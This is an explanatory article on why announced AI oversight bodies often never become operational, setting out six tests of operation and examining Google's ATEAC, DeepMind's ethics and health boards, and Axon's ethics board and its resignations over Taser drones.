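# Why announced AI oversight bodies often never become operational

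## What an AI oversight body is, and what it takes to be operational

An AI oversight body is a group whose task is to examine, advise on or restrain how an organisation or industry builds or uses artificial intelligence (AI). Governments and companies have announced many of them over the past decade or so, under names like council, board, office, institute and trust. Two bodies with nearly the same name can differ in whether they have members, money or the power to stop a product.

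Every case also involves a founder and an overseen party. The founder is the government, minister or company that creates the body and can usually change or end it. The overseen party is the organisation whose conduct the body examines. When a company creates a board to oversee its own products, it is both founder and overseen party, so the organisation with the most reason to resist the board can also close it.

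### Kinds of body

An ethics board is an internal or external committee that a company sets up to judge the ethics of its products. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) defines it a little more broadly, as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior". The members of an internal board are employees, who can more easily learn what is going on in the company, but management can disband the board at any time. One example is Microsoft's AETHER Committee, about 20 people who advise the company's leadership on AI. An external board is a separate legal entity with a contract that can oblige the company to follow the board's rulings. Schuett and colleagues expected few companies to accept such an arrangement, because it takes power away from them.

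Governments have advisory councils, such as the UK's AI Council. The government's page on the council lists 19 members from industry, universities and the public sector, whose appointments two ministers confirmed. One member came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and the council's aims included promoting the use of AI and tackling negative perceptions of it. It was an oversight body only in a loose sense, because it advised ministers on policy and had little role in restraining anyone.

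An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The UK and the US announced theirs in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that safety evaluations were central to the work of all three, such as tests of whether a model could help someone mount a cyber-attack or misuse chemistry or biology. None had regulatory powers.

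A regulator has legal powers to make rules, monitor whether companies follow them, and punish those that do not. The European Union's AI Office evaluates models, as a safety institute does, but with legal powers under the EU's AI Act.

The last type of oversight body is the company's own board of directors. Unlike an ethics board, it sets strategy and can replace senior executives. OpenAI has tried to use this power for the public good through a nonprofit board, and Anthropic through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect directors.

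### Advising, testing, deciding and enforcing

Suppose a company is about to release a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) and an oversight body thinks the release is unsafe. What happens next depends on the body's powers.

An advisory body can write to the company or the minister and recommend delay, but nobody has to follow its conclusions. The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* (2024), which governs federal advisory committees, makes their function "advisory only" and leaves decisions about their recommendations solely to the President or a federal officer. When a presidential committee submits a public report, the President or a delegate has a year to send Congress either proposals for action or reasons for inaction, but doesn't have to follow the committee's advice.

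Pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders examine a model before its public release, gives an oversight body evidence that the company may not have had. But the company still decides whether to release the model, and often whether to allow the testing at all. Araujo and colleagues thought that governmental status had probably helped the institutes negotiate access, because companies that refused risked stronger enforcement later.

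A body with the power to decide makes the choice itself. Few ethics boards have this power. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of only one that could bind its company, Meta's Oversight Board, which can overturn content decisions on Facebook and Instagram.

Enforcement is a further step, because a binding decision needs a consequence for the party that ignores it. A regulator can impose a penalty under public law, but a board whose power comes from a contract has weaker means of enforcement. Schuett and colleagues point out that such a board cannot force the company to comply, and that the worst legal consequence for the company is liability for breach of contract.

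### Authority on paper and in practice

All of these are forms of formal authority, the powers a body has on paper. De facto authority is its power in practice to change what the overseen party does. A body can have either one without the other, and the standard explanation comes from economics. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes the right to decide from effective control over decisions, and attributes the gap between them to differences in information.

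Their model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who proposes projects. Each spends effort on finding out what the possible projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability E, the agent with probability e. An informed principal picks the project she likes best, which is worth B to her. An uninformed principal does better to approve whatever an informed agent suggests, since choosing blindly could be much worse. The agent's favourite project is worth on average only a fraction α of B to her. With g(E) as the cost of her effort, her expected payoff is:

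E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

The middle term, (1 − E)·e, is the one that matters for oversight. It is the probability that the principal rubber-stamps the agent's proposal, which gives the agent real authority without the formal right to decide. With illustrative values of E = 0.1 and e = 0.9, this happens 81 per cent of the time.

If the oversight body is the principal and the AI company is the agent, a body that has a veto but cannot see the company's work will mostly approve what the company wants. This conclusion depends on the model's assumption that the two sides' interests overlap to some degree. An overseer that distrusted the company enough might refuse everything it could not check. Knowledge can also give influence to someone without formal authority. For example, an adviser who knows far more than the minister can steer a decision that formally belongs to the minister.

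Schuett and colleagues list several ways, besides information, that a board without formal power can influence a company: the board can publish its objections, its members can resign in protest (as nine of the eleven members of Axon's ethics board did in 2022), and employees can threaten to leave. These work by making it damaging for the company to ignore the board, and they depend on people outside the board caring.

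Political scientists find a similar gap among regulators. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, conclude that independence on paper is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Reading a body's charter is therefore a useful start, but it isn't enough to assess the body.

### Six tests of operation

A body is operational to the extent that it passes the six tests below. They are listed roughly from easiest to hardest for a founder to meet.

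| Test | Question | Evidence that the body passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Founding instrument | Does a text create the body and state its powers? | A statute, executive order, charter, contract or terms of reference |
| 2. People | Does the body have members and staff? | Appointment notices with names, dates and terms |
| 3. Money | Can it pay for its own work? | A budget line, an endowed trust, accounts |
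| 4. Access to information | Can it see what it has to judge? | A right to documents or models, and signs that the body has used it |
| 5. Published findings or decisions | Has it reached conclusions that outsiders can read? | Reports, rulings, test results, minutes |
| 6. Effect on an unwilling overseen party | Has the party done something it did not want to do? | A changed, delayed or withdrawn product or policy |

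The first five tests have a precedent outside AI. The UN General Assembly's *National institutions for the promotion and protection of human rights* (1993) set out the Paris Principles, a standard for national human rights bodies. They call for a constitutional or legislative text that specifies the body's composition and competence, appointments by official act for a definite term, and enough funding for the body to have its own staff and premises. The body should also be able to obtain any documents it needs and address the public directly. The Principles have no counterpart to the sixth test, because the institutions they describe give opinions and recommendations that a government can reject without breaking any rule in the Principles.

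A press release does not meet the first test, and the kind of text that does meet it also matters. A body has statutory footing when an act of a legislature creates it and sets its powers, so that a minister alone cannot abolish it or remove those powers. A body that rests on executive action, meaning an order or decision of a president, minister or department, can disappear when a successor reverses the order. In the United States, an advisory committee may not meet until its charter is filed, and the charter has to state the committee's objectives, estimated annual cost and expected frequency of meetings. The charter is therefore the obvious document to look for when checking whether an announced committee exists.

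Even a committee with a full membership can sit idle, because the same American law lets it meet only when a designated federal official calls the meeting or approves it in advance. That official must also chair or attend each meeting and may adjourn it.

Both the amount and the source of an oversight body's funding matter. Ethics board budgets range from practically nothing to tens of millions of dollars, according to Schuett and colleagues. A company that pays its board directly can use the payments as leverage. Government funding also varies widely. In 2024, the British safety institute had about £100 million to last until 2030, while its American counterpart had $10 million for 2024/25. A record of what a body has spent is stronger evidence that it is operational than an announced sum.

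An oversight body may have a formal right to information and still learn little. An external board depends on public sources and on what the company chooses to share, and Schuett and colleagues describe how a company can withhold material, delay it or bury the important part in a long document. A finding that the body could have reached only with inside access is therefore better evidence that it passes the fourth test than the formal right is.

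The fifth test is whether the body has produced output of its own, which is sometimes hard to tell from its members' other work. Araujo and colleagues found projects described on the English-language website of the Chinese AI Safety Network, a group of Chinese organisations. They could not establish whether the network had contributed to these projects or whether the participating institutions would have done the same work anyway.

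The sixth test is the hardest to apply, because when a company follows advice it already agreed with, nobody learns whether the body could have changed its plans. Good evidence shows both what the overseen party intended to do and that it did something else because of the body. Such evidence is more likely to become public when there is open conflict. A company that quietly drops a plan because it expects a refusal leaves no trace. Some bodies therefore probably have more effect than anyone can show, but it would be a mistake to assume hidden effects wherever visible ones are missing.

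### Five outcomes, and endings that are not failures

People often say that an oversight body "failed" or "never happened" when they mean different things. In the simplest case, the founder announced the body but never constituted it, so it had no founding text or no members. In a second case, the founder constituted the body, but it never met. Google's 2019 external council had eight members and planned to meet four times a year, but the company shut it down one week after announcing it. In a third case, the body worked, perhaps for years, before the founder dissolved it.

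The remaining two outcomes are easier to miss because the body still exists. In the first, its mandate changes. A new name is weak evidence for or against such a change. Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce of April 2023 became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and the AI Safety Institute soon after, gaining staff and resources along the way. Singapore gave an existing research centre the role of a safety institute, and in 2024 Araujo and colleagues could not tell whether its work had really changed. In the second outcome, the overseen party ignores the body or the founder gives it too little to work with. Scholars of organisations call the separation of an organisation's visible structures from its actual work "decoupling", and the term fits this outcome best. The same body can go through several of these outcomes in turn.

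Dissolution is easy to misread, because some bodies end when they have finished their work. Congress created the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) as a temporary body in the defence act for fiscal year 2019, according to Counsel Stack's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. By the NSCAI's own account, its 15 commissioners agreed on the final report by consensus. According to ExecutiveGov's *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted*, the commission produced five reports, and Congress included more than 19 of its recommendations in the defence act for fiscal year 2021. It dissolved on 1 October 2021. Miller (2021), in *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges*, reported that the team behind its 756-page report carried on in a new think tank with money from the commission's former chair,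 Eric Schmidt. The commission ended as planned and produced results, but it is weaker evidence about restraining AI, since its task was to recommend how the country should advance AI for its security, and Congress had asked for the advice.

Other bodies expire on a set date. An American advisory committee created by the President or an agency ends after two years unless someone renews it, so it may disappear because it finished its task, because interest faded or because someone chose to let it lapse. A founder may also replace a body with a stronger one, as when the British taskforce became an institute.

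Three questions help to separate a planned ending from a failure: whether the founding text set an end date or a finite task, whether the body had delivered its work by then, and whether a successor took over its powers, people and money. The answers can be mixed, as they were for Britain's AI Council. It had published a roadmap for national AI policy and other reports before its final meeting on 21 June 2023, and the government then invited its members to stay on as individual expert advisers. Ministers could still draw on their expertise, but the members no longer advised as a group, so the council's ending seems to fall between completion and closure.

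The nine cases in the following sections were chosen to cover a range of outcomes, including bodies that did exercise authority. Because they are not a random sample, their failure rate does not indicate the rate among AI oversight bodies in general.

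## Google's external AI council and the DeepMind ethics board

Google and DeepMind, the British AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, have set up three bodies to provide independent judgement on their AI work. The Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) closed before its first meeting. DeepMind reportedly obtained an ethics board as a condition of the sale, but the board's membership was secret. A panel that reviewed DeepMind's healthcare work published reports, but Google reportedly disbanded it in the same month that ATEAC closed.

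### Nine days in spring 2019

ATEAC grew out of a dispute over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. After staff protested against Google's work on the project in 2018, the company decided not to renew the contract and published a set of AI principles. In *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council*, Kowitt (2019) described that backlash as part of the reason for creating the council.

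Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced ATEAC on 26 March in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019). Its eight members were the privacy economist Alessandro Acquisti, the mathematician Bubacarr Bah, the language-technology researcher De Kai, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the former American diplomat William Burns, the drone entrepreneur Dyan Gibbens, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The council was to meet four times that year, starting in April, to consider problems such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google planned to publish a report summarising the discussions, but Walker did not mention giving the council any power to make decisions.

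Acquisti left first, writing on Twitter that he did not believe the council was "the right forum" for his work. He declined to explain further. Kowitt dates the tweet to 31 March, while Android Authority's *Google's week-old AI ethics group is already a hot mess* puts his departure four days after the announcement, which would be 30 March.

On Monday 1 April a group of employees published an open letter calling for James's removal. They called her anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ and anti-immigrant, and cited tweets in which she opposed the Equality Act, a bill against discrimination based on sex, sexual orientation and gender identity. According to the letter as reproduced by Boing Boing (2019), the person who took credit for appointing James had defended the choice as "diversity of thought", which the employees rejected as a "weaponization of the language of diversity". Signature counts vary with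 when they were taken. Campaigners quoted by Common Dreams (2019) claimed over 2,300 Google employees had signed, and a copy of the letter listed in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019) has 2,476 signatures.

Kelsey Piper reported in the Vox article *Google's brand-new AI ethics board is already falling apart* that by Wednesday there was a petition against Gibbens as well. According to the member biographies Google published (2019), Gibbens had managed engineering and logistics for the Global Hawk, an Air Force drone, and her company worked in energy and defence, which made her a sensitive choice so soon after Maven. Other members now had to justify staying. Floridi wrote on Facebook that asking for James's advice was "a grave error" and that he had recommended her removal, but he decided to remain. Bryson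 also stayed, and defended herself by saying that she knew "worse about one of the other people" than about James.

On 4 April Google told Vox that it was dissolving the council and added a note to Walker's original post saying that ATEAC could not function as intended "in the current environment". The council had existed for nine days and, as VentureBeat reported, had never held a formal meeting.

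### The members or the design?

One explanation for the collapse is that Google chose the wrong people. This fits the timing well, since the staff campaign was about James and Gibbens rather than the number of meetings or the lack of a veto. Acquisti's departure is harder to count as evidence because he never said what was wrong with the forum.

Several experts polled in MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* also criticized the selection of members. Patrick Lin, who directs an ethics research group at California Polytechnic State University, compared a council with one philosopher to a law council with one lawyer. Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University objected that Google had named the members without explaining how it chose them.

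Bryson wrote in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (2019) that Google had told her it wanted people who knew things the company didn't, came from varied backgrounds, and would speak bluntly but change their minds when they learned something new. She also disputed the label "ethics board", which Google had not used, and argued that an advisory council on technology did not need eight ethicists. If she is right, Google chose the members partly for their outspokenness. Publishing these selection criteria on 26 March might have changed the argument that followed, though probably not the objections to James.

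Some people saw the council's political range as a merit. In *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*, James (2019) argued that a company with so much control over the information Americans use should hear a wide range of views, including conservative ones. She was open about her own interest in the matter, as the Heritage Foundation relied on Google's products and worried about reports that Google's search results disadvantaged conservatives. Bryson, who described herself as a liberal, told the Press Herald before the closure that political diversity on the panel made sense.

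The disagreement came from different views of what the council was for. If Google wanted critics to find weaknesses in its policies, it helped to have members who disagreed with each other and with its staff, and a conservative could notice problems that a mostly liberal workforce would miss. But if the council was supposed to protect the people AI systems were most likely to harm, those people needed a reason to trust it. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness took the second view in the MIT Technology Review poll. He wanted a council that worked from international human rights law, and thought this ruled out anyone with a record of discrimination. Google's description of the council's purpose was vague enough to support either view.

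The rival explanation is that the council could not have worked with any members. In *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019), Piper called membership an "unpaid, toothless position" and argued that four meetings a year could not give anyone a clear understanding of everything Google was doing. Raicu doubted that so few meetings could redirect products that developers revise continuously. Gregory wanted the group to have the authority to refuse projects. Liz O'Sullivan, who had left another AI company over its part in Maven, told the Press Herald that companies with boards unable to restrain them seemed to be "doing it for the press". The writer Adam Greenfield could not imagine any Google advisory panel, whoever sat on it, blocking what the market demanded.

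Nobody can test these predictions directly, because the council closed before it gave Google any advice. According to Bryson, the members were going to spend their whole first meeting looking for flaws in a proposed face recognition policy. That is a much smaller job than understanding everything Google does. Eight outspoken people could well have improved the draft in a day, especially as the company had not yet settled the policy.

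The claim that no members could have made the council work therefore seems too strong if its job was to advise Google. The claim is much more convincing if the council was supposed to restrain Google, and Bryson herself wrote that Google never meant it to have executive control. Members could have talked about general lessons, but Google would have published the report on their discussions, which was to be their main formal output. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, told the Press Herald that such boards were a positive step, but accepted that a company's chief executive decides which suggestions to follow.

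The design also helps to explain why a dispute about one or two members ended the whole council. Google could have removed James and continued, as Floridi had already suggested, but it never explained publicly why it closed the council instead. It may have hoped to avoid choosing between its staff and American conservatives. If so, it failed, because James promptly accused it of giving in to "a rage mob". VentureBeat suggested that Google feared further direct action by staff after the previous year's mass walkout.

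Whatever its reason for closing the council, Google had little to lose by doing so. The announcement gave members no protected terms and no means of replacing someone who left, and the only founding texts Google published were a blog post and some biographies. The main risk in closing the council was public criticism, but by 4 April keeping it open was also drawing plenty of criticism. The choice of members seems to have provoked the attacks, and the council's weak design seems to have made it easy for Google to give in.

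Google's employees had shown more power in practice than the council was likely to have. They had no formal say over the Maven contract or the council's membership, yet the company changed course both times. Os Keyes, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, told MIT Technology Review that the episode proved direct organising worked. But organising is an unreliable substitute for oversight, because staff can only protest about what they know and must build support again for each dispute. In this case it also removed a group that was about to examine face recognition.

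### DeepMind's ethics board

DeepMind's ethics board could not have faced the same kind of public dispute over appointments, because the public did not know who was on it.

The DeepMind ethics board dates from the company's sale to Google in January 2014. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis had worried about the dangers of advanced AI from the beginning, and attached conditions to the sale. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about Hassabis and DeepMind, described two of them in Executive Functions' *The many challenges of AI safety*. Google would not use DeepMind's AI for military purposes, and an ethics committee separate from Google's corporate leadership would safeguard the technology. On paper this was a stronger arrangement than ATEAC, because Google had agreed to the board as part of its deal with the people selling DeepMind.

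But outsiders find it difficult to check a promise between two companies. The public learned of the board through a leak to a technology news site. Senior people at DeepMind later confirmed that it existed, but the company refused to say who its members were, what they discussed or whether they had met. Shead (2019) pointed out in *Google Announced An AI Advisory Council* that the board was still a mystery five years after the sale. The article appeared the day after Google introduced ATEAC with the names and photographs of eight members.

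DeepMind's safety board appears to have met at least once. *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong about Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, quotes his account of a gathering at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and identifies it as a meeting of the board. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans there and then helped launch OpenAI, a competitor. According to Mallaby, they used what they had heard to double-cross Hassabis.

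This is also a membership problem, but a different one from ATEAC's. Few people in the mid-2010s understood advanced AI and had enough standing to influence Google, and some of those few had reasons to build it themselves. The fourth test of operation requires giving members access to a laboratory's plans, which could mean giving those plans to a rival. A company would understandably become more guarded after that experience. But secrecy also makes the board impossible to assess. It published no findings, and there is no public record of Google changing a decision because of it.

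Between 2016 and 2019, according to Mallaby, Hassabis fought a secret campaign called Project Mario to get Google's leadership to accept an independent safety board. DeepMind's managers also tried to change the laboratory's legal position. They proposed options including a partial spin-out and the kind of structure nonprofit groups use, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which drew on a *Wall Street Journal* report.

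*DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* points out that DeepMind was bargaining from a weak position because Google paid for its large losses. Google ended the talks in late April 2021. Singh reported that DeepMind's work would instead be reviewed by an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives. This was close to a reversal of the 2014 terms in Mallaby's account, in which the sellers had asked for a committee separate from Google's leadership.

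Hassabis has since objected that such a board would probably fail to act well "when it came to the crunch", according to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), an essay by a former employee. He came to put more faith in mutual trust and in taking part in Google's decisions. His doubt about boards is understandable given the troubles OpenAI and Axon had with theirs. The essay replies that an executive faces the same crunch as a board member, but with less transparency and with company shares and loyalty to colleagues as competing incentives. Another weakness of Hassabis's position is that outsiders cannot tell what his involvement prevented.

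### The health panel

DeepMind Health's Independent Review Panel worked much more openly than ATEAC or the ethics board. DeepMind set up the panel in 2016, when it launched its healthcare unit, to review the unit's work with Britain's National Health Service. The panel had a defined subject and published reports, so it passes the fifth test, which the other two bodies fail.

The DeepMind Health review panel lasted about three years. In April 2019, no more than a few weeks after ATEAC ended, Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that Google was disbanding the panel. Publishing its work had not protected it. Several proposals for a better council than ATEAC, including Piper's, relied on more meetings and public recommendations. Those changes would have made ATEAC more useful and easier to judge, but Google could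 still have closed it.

### Review at Google since 2019

Ethical review continued at Google after ATEAC closed. Walker had presented the council as an addition to the internal structures that applied the AI principles, and those remained. The Star drew the contrast in a headline that week, *The Google AI ethics board with actual power is still around* (2019). DeepMind also had an internal body, the Institutional Review Committee, which oversaw its human rights policy. Schuett and colleagues credit this committee with a key role in the release of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures.

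Internal reviewers have access that outsiders lack, but they apply rules that management writes. Google's 2018 principles included a section called "Applications we will not pursue", which ruled out weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google dropped its bid for a $10 billion contract that year, which *Why I left Google DeepMind* attributes to the principles.

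On 4 February 2025 Hassabis co-authored a post announcing revised principles that no longer included either prohibition. According to the same essay, Google now asks whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. Hassabis told staff that the principles had not changed, a statement the essay calls impossible to reconcile with the deletion. The revision weakens the reviewer's position, because an employee who objects to a weapon can no longer point to a rule and has to win an argument about benefits against colleagues who want the contract. Google could reasonably say that a general weighing of benefits and harms still allows it to refuse a weapons project.

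In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, although its proposal had been among those selected. Its official reason was resourcing, but the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review, according to records described in Bloomberg Government's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). This is better evidence on the sixth test than anything known about ATEAC or the DeepMind board, because part of Google had wanted the work enough to compete for it and the company gave it up after a review. Even so, the public found out only because someone showed the records to a journalist.

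In April Google signed an agreement that lets the Pentagon use its AI on classified work for "any lawful government purpose". More than 580 employees had urged the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse. The contract advises against mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without human oversight, but the government can ask for changes to the safety settings, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*.

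Reviewers could judge the drone contest in advance because its purpose was obvious, but a general agreement lets the customer choose the uses later, in secret, which leaves a case-by-case review little to assess. *Why I left Google DeepMind* makes this objection and adds that Google has no right to veto particular uses. Its author is a committed opponent of the deal who resigned over it, but even someone who supported most military uses would be unable to check for the few they found unacceptable.

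Before the signing, the same employee had proposed a new review body in a 25-page document. Google's chief scientist would appoint its seven members, with two seats for the cloud division that sells to the Pentagon. The body would only advise, and could delay a contract by at most ten days. But a yearly report to all AI staff would disclose when management had overruled it, and management could not dissolve it without giving notice and disclosing its unresolved findings. These terms addressed the weakness that ended ATEAC by making it embarrassing to close the body quietly. Hassabis passed the document to two senior policy staff, but the employee never received an assessment from them. Google signed the Pentagon agreement later that month.

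Staff pressure also seems to count for less than it did during the Maven protests of 2018. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, compared those protests with the response to the new agreement and found that employees' leverage now appeared limited. In August 2026, Hassabis gave up the day-to-day running of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. His successor in running the unit, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

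## Axon's ethics board

Axon, an American company that sells equipment to police, set up an ethics board in 2018, a year before Google announced ATEAC. The Axon board met regularly, saw products before their release and published its advice, some of which the company followed.

Axon was called Taser until 2017, after its best-known product, a weapon that disables people with an electric shock. About 94 per cent of American police agencies have deployed Tasers, according to *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023). Axon is also the country's largest producer of body cameras, and runs an online service where police store their footage. A design decision at Axon can therefore affect policing across most of the United States.

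### How the board worked

Axon (2018) announced the board on 26 April, the day of its first meeting. Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates the company invited declined to join. Also on 26 April, more than 40 organisations, including the ACLU and the NAACP, wrote to the board asking it to rule out real-time face recognition on body cameras. They argued that the board's work would have no legitimacy unless it gave people from heavily policed communities a central role.

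*First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) describes the board's arrangements in unusual detail. The board then had eleven outside members, including technologists, lawyers and people with a background in law enforcement. Axon promised to consult them before launching any product that raised ethical concerns, and to explain its algorithms and training data. Members could send written questions to Axon's engineers, and they reported that the company had never refused them information. Few company boards can claim this much access to information, which is the fourth test of operation.

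In return, members signed non-disclosure agreements. They could discuss a product freely once it was public, but not while it was in development or if Axon abandoned it. If the board talked the company out of a product early, the public would probably never hear of it. The members did write that their discussions seemed to have changed what Axon developed.

Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two annual meetings. It also gave $20,000 to the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, which staffed the board and largely set its agenda. The centre's director, the law professor Barry Friedman, sat on the board and later chaired it.

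The board could only advise. Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, later defended this choice in an online question session quoted in Protocol's *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us* (2022). Smith wrote that the board was there to bring in people sceptical of the police. If it had governing rights, he argued, Axon would have to balance the sceptics with members friendlier to law enforcement, and the board would lose its purpose. This is a reasonable argument for letting an advisory body be one-sided, but the board's advisory role also leaves Axon free to ignore the sceptics when their advice is most inconvenient.

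### The 2019 advice on face recognition

The board spent more time on face recognition than on any other product. Members examined three possible uses on body cameras: identifying a driver who had forgotten their licence, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and spotting people on a local "most wanted" list.

In June 2019 the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify any use on body cameras. It performed poorly in real policing conditions and was less accurate for women, young people and people of colour. Besides better accuracy, the board wanted evidence that a product solved a real problem, and an open, democratic decision in each jurisdiction before its police adopted the technology.

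Smith accepted the advice with a qualification. In the statement quoted in Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech*, he said Axon would not be commercialising face matching on its body cameras "at this time". The board had asked Axon to commit to not developing face matching products at all, including for the online evidence service.

It is unclear how far this decision passes the sixth test, which requires the oversight body to have affected an overseen party against its will. Axon had told the board that no staff were working on adding face matching to a product, so it gave up an option rather than a product it was about to sell. A public refusal by the largest American camera maker still mattered, because police forces might have wanted the feature and a competitor could have offered it.

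Other episodes may be better evidence of the board's influence. According to Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), that influence also led Axon to withdraw a new software tool that collected social media data. Axon changed how it deployed automatic licence plate readers after the board raised concerns about them, according to The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school*. Members had an interest in believing that their work had mattered, but they listed the social media tool among their successes while resigning in protest, when they had little reason to flatter the company.

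### The Taser drone

In 2021 Axon told the board about ION, a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot. A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so officers facing an armed person often use a gun instead. A drone could bring the Taser within range without putting an officer in danger. American police shoot and kill over a thousand people a year, so every member thought the idea deserved serious study.

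The board spent more than a year reviewing Taser-equipped drones. Some members thought uses such as crowd control at protests should be ruled out, and the board limited its review to cases where an officer would otherwise have to get dangerously close to someone. It then designed a pilot with strict safeguards, such as requiring a supervisor to unlock the weapon before each use. Nearly all members agreed that local lawmakers should have to authorise the drones first. Axon also paid for a review of research on whether Tasers reduce violence. Only three studies had measured cause and effect, and their results were mixed. In one, Chicago police used force 10 per cent more often after getting Tasers and did not use their guns any less, although incidents fell once Axon changed its training materials.

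In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against the pilot, even with every safeguard in place. The minority thought the safeguards were good enough to justify a trial in a few cities, given how many lives the drones might save. The majority worried mainly about the police who would use them. The United States has some 18,000 police agencies that vary widely in quality, they often enforce their rules on force poorly, and officers dismissed by one agency find work at another. A careful pilot in a well-run department would be little guide to what would happen after Axon sold the product widely.

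Members had been firm about the safeguards partly because they knew that Axon might go ahead anyway. On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. A week later an Axon employee emailed Friedman that the company would develop Taser drones after all, as an answer to school shootings. The board had about 48 hours to respond. Friedman called an emergency meeting and repeatedly urged the company to wait.

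On Thursday 2 June, Axon (2022) announced plans for remotely operated drones that would incapacitate a shooter in less than 60 seconds, with a proof of concept in 2023 and a full system in 2024. Far down in the press release, Axon disclosed that most of the board had voted against police use of such drones, and said it had asked the board to consider giving further guidance.

Smith argued that the only workable response to a mass shooter was another person with a gun, and that schools could install drones much as they install fire sprinklers. MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reports that he told the Associated Press he had gone public partly because he was "catastrophically disappointed" with the police at Uvalde, who waited more than an hour before confronting the gunman. He also wanted to open the discussion to more people. Danielle Citron,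 a law professor on the board, opposed the plan but believed Smith sincerely wanted fewer people to die from bullets.

On 6 June nine of the twelve members resigned. Their statement lists nine names, though a later Associated Press article implies eight. They objected that the plan depended on constant live surveillance, which they had warned Axon against for years, and that it had no realistic chance of stopping mass shootings. Shooters often wear body armour, which can make a Taser ineffective. Drones also cannot open classroom doors, and according to Friedman, Axon proposed cutting holes in them.

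How Axon made the decision seems to have mattered to the members who left at least as much as the drone itself. Members had stayed on when the company rejected their advice before, but this time it had also broken its promise to consult them, on a use they had never evaluated. One of the nine who left, the community organiser Mecole Jordan-McBride, had voted for the earlier pilot. Smith called it "unfortunate" that members had left before Axon could address their technical questions. That complaint is less persuasive because Axon had not waited for members to explain their vote.

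### What the resignations achieved

Axon paused the project at once. Barrett (2022), in *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*, dates the pause to Sunday 5 June, the day before the members published their statement. Axon may well have known by then that they were leaving, and Friedman and colleagues write that it acted in light of the resignations. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2022), a digital rights group whose litigation director was one of the nine members who resigned, also credited the wider public protest. The two causes are difficult to separate because people were reacting in large part to the board's public opposition.

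Axon remained interested in the idea after the pause. In January 2023 Smith was again promoting drones at a company conference and talking to teachers and school boards. That July Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). In September a spokesperson said that the Taser drone was still at an early stage, with nothing to sell, and that interest was highest where it could save the lives of officers and the public. The resignations probably contributed to the delay, but technical problems or a lack of demand from schools may have too. Axon's wider drone business has since grown considerably. In November 2026 it agreed to a $1.2 billion deal to become the exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police in the United States and Canada, according to Roebuck's *Axon to become exclusive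 distributor of Skydio drones to police* (2026).

Resigning was the only sanction the members had, and it depended on publicity. Axon had already announced the school drone, and the non-disclosure agreements let members discuss anything the company had announced. Their January 2023 report on the drone contains only product information that Axon had made public. If Axon had developed the drone in secret, the members could have resigned but would have struggled to explain why.

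Members can also use this sanction only once. The threat of a mass resignation may restrain a company for years, but it ends when the members leave. Axon's board disbanded soon after the resignations, and by September 2023 its reports had disappeared from the company's website. If the members had stayed, they would have kept their access to Axon's plans, including any for face recognition, but they would also have lent their names to a company that had just bypassed them. Friedman told The Record that the work depended on trust, and that civil rights advocates had since written to say the members were right both to do the work and to stop.

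### The council that replaced it

Axon announced a new Ethics and Equity Advisory Council in September 2022. Its members are community leaders, restorative justice advocates and academics from the United States and Britain, according to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*. The council may be closer in one respect to what the civil rights groups asked for in 2018, because they wanted affected communities at the centre of the review.

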